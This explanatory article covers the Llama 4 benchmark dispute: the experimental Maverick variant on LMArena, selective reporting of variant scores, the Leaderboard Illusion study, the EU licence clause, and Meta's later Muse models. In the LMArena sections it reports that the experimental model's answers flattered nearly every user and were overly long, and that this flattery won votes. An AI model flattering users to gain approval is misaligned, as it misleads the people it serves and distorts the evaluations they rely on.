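Some test results fit the allegation. Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates models, ranked Maverick fifth of 27 on two public tests, MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). On TaxEval, one of Vals AI's private tests, Maverick came 28th of 34 and Scout 32nd. Training on the public questions would produce a gap like this, but so would less deliberate causes. Test questions get copied around the web and end up in training data by accident, developers choose between versions of a model by their public scores, and Llama 4 may just have been bad at tax questions. The Aider result is evidence against the allegation, because Aider's exercises are also public and a company determined to train on the tests could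 have done much better on them.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quoted his explanation that the team had used "different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If one version of a model is better at mathematics and another at conversation, and a company publishes the better score from each, nobody can download a single model that achieves both scores. Meta had acknowledged at launch that its LMArena score came from an experimental version of Maverick.

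This admission is damaging, but it isn't what the letter alleged. Choosing the best version for each test does not require training on the answers, and in the quoted remarks LeCun did not say that anyone had trained on them. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also notes that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. The members who doubted the letter were right to keep it separate from the broader suspicion that Meta's scores were misleading, which turned out to be correct.

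### The EU restriction

The user who started the EU thread wrote that Llama 4's licence banned anyone domiciled in the European Union from using it, and quoted a sentence to that effect. The sentence appears neither in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) nor in the acceptable use policy that forms part of it. The agreement also names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for people in the European Economic Area, which would make little sense if all of them were excluded.

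A clause near the end of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the main licence rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. It exempts end users of a product or service that contains such a model.

This restriction sounds much narrower than the thread's version, but it covers both Scout and Maverick because they are multimodal. Although the poster misquoted the policy, they were right about what it meant for a hobbyist in Berlin who wanted to download Llama 4. Lambert read the policy as prohibiting only the use of the vision features, but its wording withholds rights in the models themselves, so using Scout only for text would not avoid the restriction.

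Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* permits an employee who lives in the EU but works for an American company to use the models for that job, but not for a private project. The American company may also sell a product containing Llama 4 to European customers. The terms excluded the forum's European members, who wanted to run or alter the model themselves.

Similar terms had applied to Llama 3.2's vision models, but that release also included small text models that Europeans could use. Llama 4 included no such models.

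The poster believed Meta wanted to avoid the transparency and risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. One commenter added that Meta probably didn't mind Europeans breaking the rule, as long as EU law did not apply to the company. Lambert was more forgiving and said that many companies were struggling with the Act's side effects. Another commenter saw no need to worry, given how badly Llama 4 performed.

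The thread's other complaints about the licence were mostly sound, since Meta had kept the branding rules and limits on use from Llama 3.1. But the claim that the licence gave no freedom to redistribute was wrong, because it expressly allows redistribution with conditions. A post on the Open Source Initiative's discussion site made the main point more accurately, quoting the multimodal clause and concluding that Llama 4 was still not open source.

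### Faulty deployments and later tests

Meta's main defence was that people were judging versions of the models that had not been set up correctly. Al-Dahle said on 7 April that the company had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that the services hosting them would need several days to get their settings right.

He had a point. When Willison asked Scout to summarise a long discussion through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, the model repeated fragments of sentences until it ran out of tokens. When he tried again through the hosting company Groq, Scout followed his instructions, though its answer was very short. Lambert, who disliked the experimental Maverick's chatty manner, found the released version "quite smart" and its tone reasonable.

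Programmers then found real faults in the software that runs Llama 4. Unsloth helped correct two settings, one of which affected how the model handles positions in long texts. Meta's team and the developers of vLLM, which many hosting companies use, fixed an error in how the software scaled numbers inside the attention layers. That repair raised the score on MMLU Pro from 68.58% to 71.53%. Unsloth doesn't say which model this was, but it was probably Scout, for which Meta had reported 74.3%. If so, the repair closed about half the gap. Another tester found that Unsloth's quantized files, run with llama.cpp, were much more accurate than some hosted versions. People with enough memory to run Scout at home may therefore have had a better version of the model than those who paid for hosted access.

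Some of Llama 4's low scores were due to how the tests were marked. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several tests into one index, had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". After it began to accept them, Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, The Decoder reported. DeepSeek V3 was still ahead, with a score of 53 from before the change. But Maverick was a respectable model for people renting access, because hosting companies charged less for it than for V3, it used less than half as many active parameters, and it could read images, which V3 could not.

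The repairs helped much less with coding. Unsloth asked Scout to write a Flappy Bird clone and to complete a common informal coding test involving a heptagon. Even the unquantized model failed at both, whichever company hosted it. It fixed most of the problems after repeated attempts and requests to find and fix the bugs. Quantization and bad hosting therefore can't explain all of the weakness that people noticed.

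Llama 4 did better in a later test of long text. In September, *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) compared eleven models on five tasks, using texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 led with an average score of 0.588, while Maverick came fifth with 0.519 and Scout eighth with 0.469. Scout had the best score for summarising novels, but it answered 85% of multiple-choice questions about their plots correctly, compared with 97% for GPT-4.1.

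The difference between 15.6% and 85% does not measure how much the bug fixes improved Llama 4. Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, and the novels include well-known ones such as *Jurassic Park*, whose plots a model may have memorized even if the characters' names are changed. The comparison also left out Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which had done best on Fiction.LiveBench. Still, by then Llama 4 looked average rather than terrible on long documents, though at lengths far below the 10 million tokens Meta had advertised.

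## The Llama 4 variant on LMArena, and what Meta did next

In April 2025 the two evaluations that Karpathy had said he trusted, Chatbot Arena and the forum's comments, differed on Llama 4. Maverick entered Chatbot Arena's ranking in second place, while the most popular thread on the forum that weekend was a complaint that Llama 4 had fallen short. The two evaluations were of different models, because Meta had entered one variant of Maverick on the site, by then called LMArena, and published the weights of another.

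### How votes become scores

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models that the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the models' names appear only after the vote, so nobody can favour a model for its reputation.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one number for its strength and finds the numbers that best fit all the votes. It replaced Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts the scores after every game. Arena, as the site is now called, said the change made its ratings much more stable. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the votes, leaving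 out ties, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

With equal scores, the formula gives 50%. The experimental Maverick scored 1417. Against a model with 1317 points, the exponent is −0.25, so Maverick should win 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64% of the time. Against a model with 1267 points, it should win 70% of the time, so a model 150 points behind should still win 30% of their battles.

### From second place to 32nd

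In March, before Llama 4 came out, some forum members had a thread about possible Llama 4 prototypes on LMArena. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter later linked to the thread and suggested that Meta had probably tested seven or more models on the site, then published the best score. Meta had in fact tested far more than seven.

Meta's launch post of 5 April advertised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score was just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over the next two days, people who tried the released model found it noticeably worse than the one on LMArena. The Decoder (2025) reported that some of them had used Meta's recommended system prompt, so a missing prompt did not explain the difference. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* credited attentive testers with discovering that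 the two were not the same model. Meta's wording had already indicated this, but not how large the difference was. According to Heise, Meta explained that it had been experimenting.

LMArena responded on 8 April, saying Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also promised to change its policies, add the released Maverick to the ranking, and publish more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version so that people could judge the answers themselves.

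These showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that nearly every answer opened by praising the user and that simple questions could get thousand-word replies. Voters had still preferred many of these answers.

By 11 April the released Maverick was on the leaderboard, where a user on X pointed out that it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the rank, because neighbouring models often had very close scores and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, Karpathy's two evaluations, the LMArena leaderboard and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA, now roughly agreed about Maverick.

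The forum seems to have contributed to the dispute mostly before it began. Members had said a year earlier that chat-tuned models could game the ranking, and they had noticed the suspected prototypes. But none of the six launch-weekend threads in the AI News recap was about LMArena. The decisive evidence came from LMArena, and much of the public argument happened on X and in the press.

### Who was at fault

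Meta did not hide the variant, since both the launch post and the entry's name included the word "experimental". The Decoder wrote that other developers probably optimised their models for LMArena too. Tuning a chat model to please its users is also reasonable.

However, Meta used the score to advertise Maverick's performance relative to its cost, even though the score and the cost belonged to different models. The 1417 was no use to a forum member deciding whether to buy enough memory for Maverick, because Meta had not published the weights of the version LMArena had scored. Meta could have released that experimental version as well, or waited for LMArena to score the released one. Meta's disclosure makes this less serious than a secret substitution, but the advertising was still misleading.

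LMArena also deserves some blame. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the leaderboard to models available to the public as weights, through an API or in a widely accessible service. That version of the policy, since replaced, includes changes from mid-2025, so the rule may not have applied in April. If it did, and Meta was not offering the variant in one of its own products, LMArena should not have listed it.

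In an interview that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May, Mark Zuckerberg said such rankings were often skewed towards uses that were "not actually what any normal person does" in a product, and that Meta preferred to go by what its own users valued. This is a fair criticism of LMArena, but it is less convincing because Meta had put an LMArena score in its launch post less than four weeks earlier.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

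At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider than one model. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on LMArena, and they disclosed that the study began when one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. They therefore had an interest in the result, though much of their data was public.

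Their best-known finding concerns private testing. LMArena let some companies enter unreleased models under anonymous names, see how they scored, and withdraw them without publishing the results. The researchers collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, compared with 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on LMArena's separate ranking for models that read images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

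More variants also give a company more data, since it can see the prompts people send to its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with different amounts of this data to measure its effect. With none, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from LMArena prompts. When 70% of the training examples came from LMArena, it won 49.9%. It improved little at other tasks, so a company could climb the ranking this way without making a model much better for anything else.

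Open-weight models were generally at a disadvantage on LMArena. The 83 in the study together received 29.7% of the data, while OpenAI alone received 20.4%. Meta, an open-weight developer, was an exception because it had more private variants than any closed developer.

The paper is less clear about how much a company gains by picking its best variant. In its summary of the simulation, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. More variants should add more, so the two figures can't both be right for the same simulation. The smaller gain seems easier to believe, because if the measured scores are normally distributed, it requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the larger gain requires about 65.

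The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is unremarkable because the margins of error were about 20 points each way, but a company allowed to discard the lower score would have ranked four places higher without improving its model. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097.

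LMArena's policy partly addresses this criticism by allowing all providers to test several variants before a release, within the limits of the system. That would answer the charge of favouritism if every provider knew about it, but the researchers suspected that only some did. LMArena also promised to start publishing a list of retired models in June 2025 and all the votes behind the public leaderboard in July. But equal access to private testing does not make the scores accurate, because every company can still pick its luckiest result.

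### How much could luck explain?

Suppose a company tests seven variants that all have a true score of 1400, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, about what the margins in the Aya experiment imply. The highest of the seven scores will, by chance, average 1.35 standard errors above the true score, so a company that publishes its highest score can expect to report about 1414. With 27 equal variants, the expected excess is about 20 points.

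The Maverick gap was much larger. Neighbouring models in the Aya experiments were 3 to 4 points apart, so the 30 places between second and 32nd would span a little over 100 points. The leaders may be further apart than the models around Aya, so 100 to 150 points is a reasonable guess. By the formula above, the experimental Maverick would beat the released one in 64% to 70% of battles. Luck alone among 27 variants accounts for at most a fifth of the gap.

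Meta's variants presumably weren't equally good, though. If their measured scores had a standard deviation of 27 points, the best of 27 would be about 54 points above the average. That difference could account for up to half the gap, but much of it would reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the model. The rest of the gap probably came from tuning the variant for conversation, as LMArena's description of it suggests.

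Length and formatting do not seem to fully explain why voters liked the experimental Maverick. LMArena's style control setting estimates how much these features affect votes and adjusts the scores for them. With it switched on, the model fell only from second to fifth. Either its answers were better in other ways, or voters also rewarded things the setting does not measure, such as flattery and jokes. The published battles suggest that flattery and jokes contributed a lot to its popularity.

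Willison responded to the paper by asking how many variants a company had tried and what the discarded ones had scored, because a family of models that all do well is more impressive than one winner out of 21. He also reported that Karpathy had discussed the paper and proposed OpenRouter as another source of rankings. OpenRouter can show which models people choose for their own work, although those choices depend on price as well as quality.

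### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, would probably have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard. A company that wants a score listed before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model public within two weeks of the score and give Arena access to it for at least 30 days. If the released model is different, Arena removes the entry until it can test again.

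Under the rules, LMArena also marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has collected enough new ones. If a variant won its private test partly by chance, the new votes should lower its score.

Companies may still test several variants in private, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how many. Singh and colleagues had recommended allowing perhaps three at a time and publishing every score. Arena adopted neither recommendation, so outsiders don't know how many variants a company tested to get its ranking. A company can also still tune a model to Arena voters' taste, as long as it releases that model.

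The policy also has a gap that matters to people who run models at home, because a model qualifies for the leaderboard if the public can reach it through an API, even if nobody can download it. A company could therefore list a chat-tuned version that it only hosts and publish different weights under a similar name. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the policy, requires global API access but still does not require downloadable weights. A forum member has to check that the leaderboard entry's exact name matches the model file.

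### From Llama to Muse

Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved, and then sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. According to LeCun, many people left and more would follow.

LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and thought large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He had also ended up reporting to Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, whom he called inexperienced. Meta hired Wang in June 2025 as part of an investment in Scale AI. The Decoder puts the investment at $14 billion, while *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) puts it at $15 billion. But Meta's later decisions fit LeCun's account that the company had given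 up on the Llama 4 team.

Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Few forum members could have run it. With nearly 2 trillion parameters, it would have needed about 1,000 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, or 42 graphics cards with 24 GB each. Its main value to them would have been indirect, as with the 405B.

In April 2026, Meta's new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, replaced Llama in the company's chatbots with Muse Spark, a closed model. Members of r/LocalLLaMA could not download Meta's new flagship, although the forum was named after Llama and many of its favourite models had come from Meta.

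Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that the model normally needs about 55 GB of memory, but that Meta had cut this to under 20 GB by storing the weights at 4 bits. The model therefore fits on a single 24 GB card. Meta had not given owners of such cards a new general-purpose model of about this size since it held back Llama 2 34B.

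Meta trained Muse Glimmer on text generated by its closed Muse Spark models, so home users benefited from them indirectly. Muse Glimmer answers faster by using speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts the text and the main model checks it. Meta said that quantization caused "minimal to no degradation" on agentic tasks, where a model carries out a job in several steps. Meta also reported that Muse Glimmer beat two rivals of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks, which makes it competitive with them but not clearly better.

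Muse Spark Open followed in October, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. At 4 bits it needs 408 GB, twice as much as Llama 4 Maverick needs. That would fill seventeen 24 GB cards, leaving no memory for the conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open-weight model by a clear margin, though behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without it and another new American model, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been ahead of the best Western one. A few days earlier, Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

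The licence for Muse Spark Open is in some ways stricter than Llama 2's. Companies that deploy the model need a separate agreement with Meta if their whole business makes more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Many companies make that much, while only a handful were affected by Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses, so the model is not open source.

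Lambert also found that the terms cover the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether people can safely use those outputs to train other models. Llama 3.1's licence had expressly allowed such training. He expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but he thought such a complicated licence was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back developers.
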